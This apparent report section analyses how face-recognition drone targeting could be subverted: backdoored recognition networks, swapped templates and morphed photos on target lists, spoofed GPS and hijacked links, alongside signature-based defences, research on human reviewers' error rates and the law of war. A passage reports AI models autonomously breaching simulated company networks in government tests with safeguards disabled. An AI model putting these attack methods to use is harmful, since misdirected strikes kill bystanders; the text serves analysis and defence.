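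To redirect the weapon with a trigger, the enemy would first have to get the compromised network into it. The wanted man would also have to be wearing the trigger in whichever photograph the army obtained, and a bystander would have to wear it in front of the drone. A popular cap would put more bystanders at risk but be more likely to turn up in the acceptance tests and expose the backdoor. The backdoor would be harder to discover if the trigger were a rare object, but the enemy would then have to get the victim to wear it.

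A backdoor that let one person match everybody on the list would be more dangerous, since it would work even if the list contained only ordinary photographs. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes an early attack of this kind that altered 1% of the training data and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker controlled the whole training process, and the network should fail any serious acceptance test because it was only 94% accurate on normal pictures. When Le Roux and colleagues tried to make a trigger match many people on modern networks, it succeeded at most 15.2% of the time.

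The edit that merges two people is the most plausible way to redirect a weapon, because the victim need not wear or do anything. The enemy would still have to predict whom the army will hunt, choose a victim who is likely to pass the drone, and deliver the edited network before the army locks its software. The wanted man would also remain at risk, since the network can still recognise him. An enemy with that much access would usually gain more by hiding his own people, unless he wanted the army to kill a rival or a public figure.

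*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls attacks that require changing the training data "far from feasible", because attackers often know little about the system. This is a good reason to doubt that an outsider could target a particular weapon by poisoning pictures on the web, but it applies much less to a supplier, contractor or insider, who knows which network the army uses and may have legitimate access to it.

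## Hacking the target list, the video feed or the weapon

An intruder may be able to redirect a weapon without altering its recognition network, because changing the target list or the video can influence whom the network finds. No public record describes such an attack on a weapon that uses face recognition, but the weaknesses it would exploit are better documented. The US military has used biometric devices without encryption, its testers have found serious flaws in nearly all the weapons they examined, and researchers have brought down a drone with false navigation signals.

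### From enrolment to the strike

Facial data may pass through many computers before it reaches a weapon. Biometric Update's *US Army begins fielding next-generation battlefield biometrics system* describes equipment that a military police battalion in North Dakota received in May 2026. Soldiers use mobile devices or laptop kits to record faces, fingerprints, irises and voices. Under a 2024 plan, each record travels through a gateway in a government cloud to the military's central database, which holds more than 13 million identities, and possible matches return by the same route. The equipment can work while disconnected.

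The Army says this system helps commanders identify combatants and manage prisoners, and no public source connects it to a weapon. But the data for a drone's target list would probably have to follow a similar route, after which an analyst would select the entries and a technician would load them onto the aircraft. The table shows what an intruder could change along the way.

| What the intruder changes | Likely effect | Main protection |
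|---|---|---|
| A face template on the target list | The weapon searches for a person the intruder chose | Signed list entries |
| The name attached to a face | Officers act on another person's file | Signed records, checks against the original source |
| The match threshold | Bystanders match at random, or nobody matches | Signed settings, fixed limits |
| The video | A false face appears, or a real one disappears | Authenticated video |
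| The navigation signal | The weapon searches the wrong place | Encrypted signals, other sensors |
| The command link, by jamming it | The weapon usually aborts, unless its makers set it to carry on | Safe behaviour on a lost link |
| The command link, by taking it over | The weapon obeys the intruder | Authenticated commands |
| The software, through a false update | Anything the software controls | Signed updates |

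### Replacing one face

In the earlier three-number example, the wanted man's template is (1, 2, 2), and a bystander with the template (2, −2, 1) scores 0 against him. Suppose an intruder replaces the wanted man's template with the bystander's but keeps the name. A new picture of the bystander gives the template (2, −1, 2), which scores 0.89 against the altered entry, well above the threshold of 0.5. The wanted man now scores 0 and can walk past undetected.

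Everything else about the weapon works normally. Its log shows a strong match under the wanted man's name, and the cryptographic hash of its network is correct because nobody has altered the network. A second face match just before the strike gives the same wrong answer. Requiring several networks to agree does not help either if they all compute their templates from the photograph the intruder has substituted.

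People reviewing the list may also miss the change. If the system stores photographs and templates separately, an officer could see the right photograph beside somebody else's template, and nobody can recognise a face from 512 numbers. A simple precaution is to recompute every template from the approved photograph when a technician loads the list.

Unlike hacking, jamming cannot give a drone new targets, because it only drowns out a radio signal with noise. The drone usually aborts its mission, and if it carries on, it still searches for the people already on its list.

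Changing the threshold is a cruder way to redirect a weapon, because the intruder cannot choose the victim. In the earlier invented bell-curve example, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the chance of at least one false match among 200 bystanders from 0.6% to 99%. A sudden rise in matches might warn an operator, but not if the drone attacks at the first match.

### Blended photographs

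A morph is a photograph that blends two faces so that software matches it to both people. It could reach a target list without hacking, for example if an informant supplied it as a picture of the wanted man.

This can work because of the geometry of face templates. If two strangers' templates are at right angles, their similarity score is 0. A template halfway between them is 45 degrees from each and scores 0.71 against both. For example, if the wanted man's template is (1, 2, 2) and the bystander's is (2, −2, 1), adding them gives (3, 0, 3), which scores 0.71 against either man. In general, if two people's templates score s against each other, the halfway template scores √((1 + s) / 2) against each.

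In the bell-curve example, pictures of the same person score 0.5 on average. A perfect morph would score about 0.35 on average against pictures of either man. With a threshold of 0.4, a single picture of the bystander would then match about a third of the time, instead of once in 32,000 comparisons. Real morphs work less well, because blending two pictures does not exactly blend their templates, and new photographs differ from the ones used to make the morph.

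*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) demonstrated the danger for border control by showing that commercial software matched photographs blended from two people's faces to both people. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! said that one of its members had obtained a genuine passport with a photograph blending the member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. Neither case involved a weapon or a distant camera.

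An attempt to redirect a drone is harder to detect if the attacker uses a morph rather than a swapped photograph. An analyst who compares the morph with another picture of the wanted man may still get a match, and an officer may see a reasonable likeness. However, the drone may find the wanted man before it finds the person the attacker wants it to target. An army can largely avoid morphs by using photographs taken by its own staff, but it may not have one of a man it has never captured.

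### False video and false positions

In an injection attack, the intruder bypasses the camera and feeds false images directly into the system. The images could show the wanted man's face in a place he has never visited, or repeat yesterday's footage. Checks for masks and posters may not help, because the false video can show what looks like a living person.

On a drone that processes its own video, the video may travel only a few centimetres along a cable, so an intruder would need to tamper with the hardware or software beforehand. Video sent to a ground station is more exposed. In 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used software costing as little as $26 to intercept unencrypted live video from American Predator drones. Officials said they had no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight, and the case does not show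 that outsiders could replace the video.

Navigation signals are easier to fake from outside. A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with imitations that have slightly different timing. A timing error of one millionth of a second changes the measured distance to a satellite by about 300 metres. Civilian signals are unencrypted, which makes them much easier to imitate than military ones.

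The best public proof comes from a 2012 test at White Sands in New Mexico. Todd Humphreys and his colleagues at the University of Texas sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone from about 600 metres away. The drone's software wrongly calculated that the drone was rising and made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground. The drone used civilian GPS signals, and the researchers had permission to attack it.

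Claims from actual conflicts are harder to verify. Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011, and an Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed its communications link and used false navigation signals to make it land. American officials blamed a malfunction, and how Iran captured the drone remains uncertain. In November 2024, Ukraine's air force said it had shot down 76 of 188 Russian drones in one night and that most of the others had vanished from its radar, probably because of electronic warfare. That claim comes from one side in the war and does not distinguish jamming from false signals.

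If false signals send a drone to the wrong market, face recognition can limit the harm because the drone still needs a match before it attacks. A weapon that attacks a set of coordinates has no comparable check. The wanted man is not at the market, so any match would be false, but the drone may not find one. If 10,000 people pass the camera and the false match rate is one in a million, the chance of at least one false match is about 1%. At a rate of one in 10,000, it is about 63%.

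Taking over the command link gives an intruder more control. In 2016 the security researcher Nils Rodday showed that he could hijack an expensive professional drone of a type police use, because its radio links were poorly protected. Military links should have better protection, so his experiment is weak evidence that an armed drone could be hijacked the same way. A false software update would give an intruder even more control, since it could replace the facial recognition network, its threshold and the program that checks the target list.

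### Unencrypted devices and missing records

The US military's handheld biometric devices can lack basic protections for years. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Control and Accountability of DoD Biometric Data Collection Technologies* (2023) examined devices that soldiers use overseas. Staff at US Army Central and US Special Operations Command Europe said their devices were not encrypted. Army personnel said most SEEK II devices were encrypted, but the 2015 version and the older HIIDE, which the military withdrew in 2015, were not.

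Since 2007 the department had required encryption for unreleased data on mobile computers and removable storage. The problem arose partly because its biometrics directive did not specify whether this rule covered biometric devices. However, the DoD Inspector General reviewed records that included 3,930 Army devices and found the military's controls for tracking biometric devices adequate.

Disposal was less reliable. Units used different forms to certify that they had wiped a device, and no biometrics rule required them to give the disposal agency proof. The agency had neither the authority nor the expertise to check. The evaluation warned that enemies could use data left on the devices to identify and track American personnel and people who had helped them.

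The Intercept reported in August 2021 that the Taliban had seized HIIDE devices, which the American military used to collect biometric data, as they advanced through Afghanistan. Its sources did not know how much of the data the Taliban could use. In 2022 members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought six used American biometric devices online. The New York Times reported that one of them, a SEEK II that cost $68, held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq. Another held data that appeared to belong to American service members.

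These incidents exposed data, but they do not show that anyone could change the central database. The more direct danger is that an enemy could copy the photographs into its own face recognition system to hunt the people in them. The enemy would not need the American software, because any face recognition system can compute new templates from a photograph.

The Department of Defense promised to correct its directive, *DoDD 8521.01E* (2016), by the end of 2024. That December, Congress made the correction a legal requirement through Section 1523 of the annual defence act, which gave the department until June 2025 (180 days) to add rules on encryption, wiping devices and keeping proof that they had been wiped. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April 2026 that the department had still not published the update. The public copy of the directive was last changed in October 2018.

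The Army has since issued its own regulation on biometric data, effective from 21 July 2026. Zavada (2026), in *Biometric Program and DoD Biometric Data Management*, writes that it covers the storage and security of data in the Army's repository. She does not mention encryption on handheld devices. The regulation may contain the missing rules, but only people with a military access card can read it, and an Army regulation would not replace a directive that also binds the other services.

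### What testers found in American weapons

Audits of complete weapons offer more direct evidence than lost devices about whether an intruder could change what a weapon does. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the GAO reported that military testers found critical weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. Two testers got into one system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Some testers could copy, change or delete data, and an intruder would need that access to alter a target list.

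Operators did not always recognise an attack. The GAO described a warning system that correctly detected testers' activity, but users had learned to ignore it because it always showed red. Another test report showed that developers had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses found earlier. Some programme officials dismissed test results as unrealistic, although the testers had only days or weeks, while a hostile state could spend years on an attack.

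The GAO did not name the weapons, and some testers started with access that an outsider would have had to gain first. Developers may also have fixed many of the flaws since the GAO reported them. In a 2021 follow-up, the GAO found that the department had made progress, but that three of the five contracts examined had contained no cybersecurity requirements when the military signed them. A supplier might then charge extra to add protection that the military assumed it had already bought.

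In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, which oversees cyber tests of major weapons, cut by about half, to 46 people. The cut leaves fewer people to find flaws such as default passwords, though it does not by itself make any weapon less secure.

### Why attack the list instead of the weapon?

An intruder who fully controls an armed drone can aim it at anybody and has no need to attack its face recognition. But an intruder is more likely to steal an account that can change a target list than one that can launch a weapon, because many people may be able to edit the list without being able to fly a drone. Analysts add photographs, contractors maintain databases and allied armies share records.

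A changed list is also harder to notice than a hijacked drone. Operators may see a hijacked drone turn away from its route, but a drone with a swapped template stays on course and records a successful match. The army might learn of the mistake only when the victim's family identified him, and it would probably suspect bad intelligence before hacking. EFF said in its 2018 white paper that a weapon's owners may take longer to realise an enemy has compromised it when nobody is near it. Meanwhile, one altered entry could spread to every drone that received the list.

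The objection is stronger if the intruder can reach other targeting data. Coordinates are easier to change than a face, and many more weapons use them. The strike on the school in Minab, which resulted from old data rather than hacking, shows that a wrong location can pass several reviews. Swapping a face makes sense mainly when the intruder wants a particular person dead, does not know where that person will be, and wants the army to take the blame.

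Most enemies would probably find it more useful to read the list or delete names from it than to put someone else's photograph on it. By reading it, they would learn whom the army is hunting and perhaps which informants had talked. Deleting a commander's entry would protect him without the need for another person's photograph, and a search that finds no match would raise much less suspicion than the death of a bystander.

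### What AI has changed

By late 2026, AI could carry out much of the work of breaking into a computer network. In December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a test by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI research body. The models had to compromise Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no route planted for them to find. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

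AI models had quickly become better at carrying out cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier test, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The AI Security Institute found that it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

The conditions of the December test made an attack easier. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

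The test did not involve a weapon or a military network. Armed forces can watch for intruders and keep their most sensitive computers off the internet, so the result does not show that AI can reach a target list or that anyone has used it to do so. But it weakens the assumption that only a state with a large team of specialists could attempt such an attack. The easiest place to attack along the list's route may be a contractor's office network, which is more like the simulated company than a drone is.

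Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, and exploited no new kinds of weakness. Over the summer, models from four leading companies had also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

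This matters for weapons because the GAO's testers also relied on basic flaws, including easily guessed passwords. AI makes it easier to search thousands of machines for such mistakes, but it can also help defenders. The NCSC's head said that developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

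EFF noted that computers built into other equipment rarely get automatic security updates. If a drone uses the same software as an ordinary server, a published patch may reveal to attackers a weakness that remains on the drone until its next overhaul. Finding flaws faster could therefore make commercial servers safer but leave older weapons more exposed.

### Protecting the list, the video and the link

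A digital signature can reveal most changes to a target list. The officer who approves an entry uses a secret key to compute a code from its contents, including the photograph, template, name and threshold. The drone carries a public key that can check the code but cannot create a new one, so an enemy who captures the drone cannot sign a false list. If an intruder changes even one number in the template, the check fails and the drone rejects the entry.

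Signatures do not reveal a mistake or a morph that was already in the file when the officer approved it. They also fail if an intruder steals the secret key. An army can reduce that risk by requiring signatures from two people who use separate computers. Each list needs a version number and an expiry date, because the signature on an old list stays valid after headquarters issues a new list with somebody removed.

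Encryption keeps an enemy from reading the target list, but does not prove who wrote it, so a weapon needs both encryption and digital signatures. To use an encrypted list, the drone must carry a secret key or receive one in flight, and an enemy might recover that key from the wreckage. Giving every drone a different key and only the entries for its mission would limit how much of the list the enemy could then read.

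Cameras can sign video in a similar way. If each frame carries a signature, the time and a running number, the receiver can reject false or repeated footage. This stops an intruder between the camera and the matcher, but not one who controls the camera's software. It also does not stop a decoy such as a poster, because the camera will correctly sign genuine footage of it.

To guard against false satellite signals, a drone can compare its satellite position with its motion sensors and with landmarks on the ground, and call off the attack if they don't match. A geographical limit alone offers little protection, because a false signal can make the drone's navigation system place it inside the permitted area when it is outside.

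The time limit suggested earlier for drones that lose contact could be very short. A drone might need a new signed permission every 30 seconds to stay armed, so that jamming disarms it. This interruption is easier to accept in a hunt for one person, which can usually resume another day, than for a weapon defending soldiers under fire.

Armies would also have to add these protections to equipment already in service. The Army's main biometric collection system is about two decades old, and Biometric Update reports that the next support contract could determine how long it remains in use alongside its replacement. Until the Army retires it, records from old devices can enter the same database as records from new ones, so securing only the new devices would leave the database open to attack through the old ones.

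## Whether human checks catch wrong identifications

Encryption and digital signatures cannot prevent a false match between two people who look alike. An army could have a person confirm each match before a strike, but this protects bystanders only if the reviewer sees evidence that does not repeat the software's mistake, judges it correctly when the software is wrong, and has enough time and the freedom to refuse.

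Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Oliverio. She warned that the person making the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

No one appears to have published measurements of how often soldiers catch wrong face matches before a strike. The available evidence comes from passport office staff and volunteers, who had better photographs than a drone usually takes and did not work under fire.

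### How well people match strangers' faces

People easily recognise a friend in a bad photograph but find it much harder to match two pictures of a stranger. On standard tests with good photographs, the average person gets 20% to 30% of the answers wrong, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025).

Matching faces for a living does not seem to make people better at it. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked passport officers to compare photographs with people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In another test, they did no better than students.

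In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues studied a task closer to an analyst's search for a gunman. Commercial software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight faces most similar to an applicant's. Reviewers then had 18 seconds to decide whether any of the eight was the applicant. The researchers had put an older photograph of the applicant in half of the lists.

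| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

A reviewer who rejected every list without looking would have scored 50%. The passport officers, who checked about 60 such lists a day in their jobs, scored slightly lower. Scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85% and had no relation to years of service, so an army would do better to choose reviewers by test results than by experience.

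The examiners' higher score may come from training, talent or working with other specialists, and seven examiners are too few to measure it precisely. Examiners picked a wrong face, the mistake that endangers bystanders, less often than the other groups did, but they missed the right face just as often. White and colleagues note that examiners' expertise is most evident with good images and longer viewing times, and a drone may provide neither.

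### Why a lookalike chosen by software is hard for a person too

When a reviewer checks a drone's alert, the software may already have compared thousands of people with the target and reported only the few who resemble him most. White and colleagues suspect that this kind of selection made their lists so difficult. In earlier tests, people had chosen the lookalikes from much smaller collections.

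*Fine-grained face verification* measured how much lookalikes reduce human accuracy. People correctly judged 99.85% of the 6,000 pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, an easy academic benchmark in which half the pairs show two different people. When the researchers replaced those 3,000 pairs with pairs of lookalikes, accuracy fell to 92.03%. If nearly all the additional mistakes were on the new pairs, people misjudged roughly one lookalike pair in six.

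Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested people on mistakes made by current commercial software. They used four algorithms to find pairs of different people with high similarity scores, and 801 untrained volunteers judged them. Each volunteer saw nine of these pairs and three pairs in which both photographs showed the same person. The photographs were excellent, and the volunteers did not know the software's results.

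| Share of stranger pairs that score as high | False matches that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | About 10% |
| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% |

A stricter match threshold leaves only the closest lookalikes, so reviewers catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. This is not a reason to loosen the threshold. Moving it from a false match rate of one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 makes false matches 100 times rarer, while the share that reviewers accept rises about two and a half times. The number that get past both the software and the reviewer therefore falls by a factor of about 40. (This is a rough estimate, since the researchers used only the highest-scoring pairs in each band and none above the one-in-a-million level.)

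The volunteers also rejected a third of the pairs that did show the same person. Those pairs were the software's lowest-scoring true matches, so reviewers would probably accept a larger share of typical true matches.

These results suggest how much reviewers could help the army in the earlier example, where 1,000 people are on the list and 10,000 are on the road. The software produces 0.9 correct alerts and 10 false ones a day. If reviewers accept 21% of the false alerts and between two thirds and all of the correct ones, the share of correct alerts rises from 8% to between 22% and 30%. Reviewers would remove about eight false alerts a day, but most of the matches they confirm would still be wrong. The real figures could be worse, because the drone's pictures would be poorer and the experiment left out twins.

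How well people catch false matches also depends on the software. In the strictest band, volunteers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from one algorithm as from another, although the two algorithms were about equally accurate on their own. A buyer who wants a human check should therefore test the software and the reviewers together.

### How the software's answer sways the reviewer

A soldier who has to confirm a match already knows the software's answer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some also saw an earlier decision about the pair, which biased their ratings towards it. The effect did not depend on whether the decision was attributed to a computer or a person. A second officer who knows the first one's decision may therefore add little protection.

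Warnings may not stop reviewers from deferring to the software. Hua and colleagues describe an early experiment in which people followed a computer's answers even when told to ignore them. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the software influenced people more when surgical masks made faces harder to see. Scarves and poor images may also have this effect, so reviewers could rely most on the software when it has the least evidence for a match.

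What the screen shows somewhat affects reviewers' judgments. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed some people the software's similarity score and others only its yes-or-no answer. Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the answer were more inclined to say "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. A weapon's screen should therefore show the score and the threshold, provided the reviewer knows the score is not a probability.

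People also miss errors more often when errors are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs of faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of the mismatched pairs when only a tenth were. This matters most in the best case for face recognition, when the system is searching for one man who is certainly in the crowd. Nearly every alert is correct in that case, so the reviewer gets used to approving alerts and is more likely to approve the rare wrong one.

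Following the software is often the right thing to do, though. In an experiment by Hua and colleagues, 129 people judged pairs of faces, then saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their minds. Seeing the system's answers made them more accurate on average, but still less accurate than the system alone, so they overruled more of its correct answers than wrong ones. When the system was wrong, its advice made them less accurate than they had been on their own.

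Recording a first impression is therefore not enough if the reviewer can revise it later. It would be safer if the reviewer judged the pair without seeing the software's answer, and the weapon attacked only if both found a match. The army could mix in pairs that it knows show different people, so that the reviewer cannot assume the software flagged every pair. This would also let the army measure how many false matches each reviewer accepts. However, more real targets would escape, since either the software or the reviewer could stop an attack.

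### Time, the freedom to refuse and Lavender

Hua and colleagues report that people with no time limit typically decide whether two faces match within five or six seconds. The researchers limited viewing to two, five or ten seconds and found that the software's help improved accuracy most at two seconds, when people had the least chance to form their own view.

Mysyshyn told Congress that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. A few minutes are enough for a reviewer to compare a face with a photograph, but not to find a second photograph or ask an informant why he named the man.

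Laboratory studies are weak evidence of whether officers feel free to reject a match, because volunteers risk nothing by disagreeing with the software. An officer may have more reason to approve a match than to reject it, since his superiors may blame him if he rejects a correct match and a wanted man escapes, but the army may never learn that a man it killed was misidentified. Human Rights Watch also warns that people tend to rely too much on software when they are under pressure to produce many targets quickly.

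The best-known reports of hurried checks concern the Israeli program Lavender, which scored people's suspected links to armed groups and, as far as anyone has confirmed, did not match faces. According to Human Rights Watch, officers chose the score above which a person could become a target. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200 describes a similar system that could treat sharing a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones as suspicious. A reviewer cannot check a score based on such behavior by looking at someone's face.

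In *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, Andersin (2025) traces the figures given earlier (37,000 names in six weeks and a 10% error rate) to the magazines +972 and Local Call, which interviewed Israeli intelligence officers. The magazines also reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man. This check would catch few mistakes, because most of the people Lavender wrongly marked were presumably also men.

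The Israeli military describes a tool of this kind as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and says commanders make the final decision to attack. This could be true even if the reports of very short checks are also true, since a commander can formally decide after such a check. Andersin cautions that the reporting is limited and hard to verify. She also suggests that face recognition may have supplied some of the system's data, but she infers this from an officer's general remarks about locating people on a list.

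If the reported figures are right, a lack of time does not fully explain the short checks. The system produced about 880 names a day, and at 20 seconds each, one officer could review them all in about five hours. Spending 20 minutes on each name would have taken about 37 officers on eight-hour shifts, which a large army could probably have found. Some targets may have been urgent, but probably not all 37,000.

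### Does a human check lose its point above 97.53%?

Rosenzweig and Pacholska argue that a human check is unnecessary if the images are good and the software's "confirmation rate" is above the human recognition rate, which they give as 97.53%, especially when the timing of the attack is crucial. Once software also outperforms people in poor field conditions, they see no logical reason to prefer human confirmation. For now, however, they regard a human check as the main safeguard and probably the only one.

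The source cited for the 97.53% figure is a 2017 Biometric Update news item, *Ping An Technology developing AI face recognition technology with record results*. It reports that software from the Chinese company Ping An scored 99.60% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, compared with 97.53% for the human eye, but it gives no source for the human figure.

The number almost certainly comes from a 2009 experiment on that benchmark. Ten paid online workers judged each of the 6,000 pairs, and the researchers averaged their answers. With the original photographs, accuracy was 99.20%. It fell to 97.53% when the researchers blacked out nearly everything except the face. When they hid the face and left only the hair, clothes and background, accuracy was still 94.27%.

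The figure therefore measures the combined judgement of ten people who could not see the surroundings, not human accuracy in general. In a later test, people scored 99.85% on the same benchmark and 92.03% with lookalikes, while the passport officers scored 48.1% on lists from real software. For a weapon, the relevant measure is how accurately people judge the alerts that particular weapon produces.

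The term "confirmation rate" also blurs three quantities that a percentage might describe.

| A figure of 98% as | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | The software judged 98% of the test pairs correctly | How often it would match a bystander in this crowd |
| Similarity score | Two face templates are close on the developer's scale | How many strangers would score as high |
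| Chance that an alert is right | 98 of every 100 such alerts identify the target | Whether this holds for another crowd or weaker intelligence |

Software that gets 98% of benchmark pairs right could have a false match rate of 2%. In a market with 200 bystanders, it would produce about four false alerts, so even if the target were there and correctly flagged, only about one alert in five would be right. The software would be far too dangerous to use without a check, even though its benchmark score is higher than the 97.53% reported for people.

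Human review can correct some of the software's errors even when the reviewer is less accurate than the software. Edakoth and colleagues tested volunteers who were much less accurate than the software but still rejected about 79% of its false matches, even in the strictest band. The value of review depends on how many of the software's errors the reviewer catches, and on how much delay and how many lost targets the review causes. Review helps less if people and software make the same mistakes, and Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that they tend to fail on the same pairs.

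Rosenzweig and Pacholska are more convincing when they say that exhausted soldiers make more mistakes, while software does not get tired. They add that soldiers may have to risk their lives to confirm who someone is. Research on border checks supports the point about fatigue. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports that people become considerably worse at spotting mismatched faces over one long session, and also under time pressure. A frightened soldier at the end of a long day may therefore catch very few wrong identifications.

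A soldier being too tired to check an identification properly is a reason to give the job to a rested reviewer at headquarters, if the drone's link allows it, or to call off the attack. It does not make the software's answer more reliable. Smoke and darkness make both the soldier and the software less accurate, and Rosenzweig and Pacholska write that recognition errors can reach 20% or more with poor images.

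### Would a reviewer notice an attack?

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, argue that adversarial attacks strengthen the case for human control. Small changes to a picture have led neural networks to classify a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle, mistakes no human operator would make. They write that this weakness is inherent in today's deep learning, so developers cannot simply patch it and a human has to serve as a "fail-safe". They think a human would still be needed even if autonomous weapons outperformed soldiers on average, because the weapons could still fail disastrously in an unusual situation.

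The argument that human checks catch wrong identifications is strong for weapons that classify objects but weaker for face recognition. People rarely confuse objects as different as a bus and an ostrich, but they often mistake one stranger for another. An enemy who expects a human check could also choose a victim who resembles the target, which would make the error harder to notice.

Amoroso and colleagues concede that attackers can mislead a decision-support system too, and distort its explanations. In one experiment, software correctly recognised a truck in an altered picture, but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky behind the truck. Such an explanation could mislead a reviewer who looks only at the features the software highlights.

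Whether a human notices an attack depends on which part of the system the enemy has changed. The table gives an answer for each attack described earlier. These answers are inferences and assume a clear image.

| Attack | What the reviewer sees | Would they notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pattern on a bystander's face | Two different faces, one with a strange sticker | Probably |
| Backdoor triggered by a cap | Two different faces under the same cap | Probably, unless the cap hides much of the face |
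| Network edited to confuse two people | Two different faces | Yes, unless the two look alike |
| Face template swapped, photograph unchanged | Two different faces | Yes, if the screen shows the original photograph |
| Realistic mask of the wanted man | Two faces that look the same | Perhaps, from the way the person moves |
| Photograph swapped on the target list | Two pictures of the same bystander | No |
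| Disguise or deleted entry that hides the wanted man | Nothing, because there is no alert | No |

A human check is most useful against attacks on the recognition network, because a pattern or backdoor changes the face template but hardly changes what a person sees. If an enemy had edited the network to confuse Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson, as in the earlier experiment, any reviewer would reject the match at a glance. This advantage disappears at long range, because a face only 18 pixels wide gives a reviewer little more information than the software has.

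A human reviewer cannot catch the error if an intruder has replaced the target's photograph with a bystander's. The bystander matches the photograph, so a reviewer who is better at comparing faces is more likely to approve the strike. As with an accidental filing mistake, the reviewer would need a photograph from a separate source, and the intruder must not have reached that source too.

Amoroso and colleagues support a proposal for weapons to store a secure record of each attack, to show that a human was properly involved. For face recognition, the record could include the photographs the reviewer saw, how long they looked, and the answer they gave before seeing the software's result. Investigators could then tell whether a wrong identification came from a swapped photograph or a careless approval, though only after the strike.

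People recognize familiar faces much better than unfamiliar ones, so someone who has met the wanted man may check an identification better than a trained stranger. A former prison guard, for example, might see immediately that the photograph on the list shows the wrong man. But armies will often have nobody like that available, and an informant who knows the target could lie to protect him or to have a rival killed.

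## What the law of war requires of a fallible recognition system

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, but an attack that kills a bystander because a reviewer approved a false match is not automatically unlawful. Courts and investigators ask what the attackers did to avoid the mistake and what they could have known beforehand. No law-of-war treaty mentions face recognition, and no court appears to have judged a strike that followed a face match, so the three cases below apply general rules to hypothetical strikes.

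### The duty to verify, and what counts as doubt

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It allows attacks on enemy fighters, and on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Before an attack, the people who plan or order it must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is lawful. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, considering both military needs and civilian safety. The same people must cancel the attack if they learn that the target is protected, and if they doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.

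The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, though they accept versions of many of its rules. For example, Rosenzweig and Pacholska note that the US military's manual requires "feasible precautions" but leaves out the word "everything".

They also report that it is generally agreed that an attacker does not need absolute certainty, but that how much certainty is enough is still debated. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an attacker may not target someone if it is unreasonable, given the available information, to believe that the person is a combatant. Britain considers that the rule on doubt applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops.

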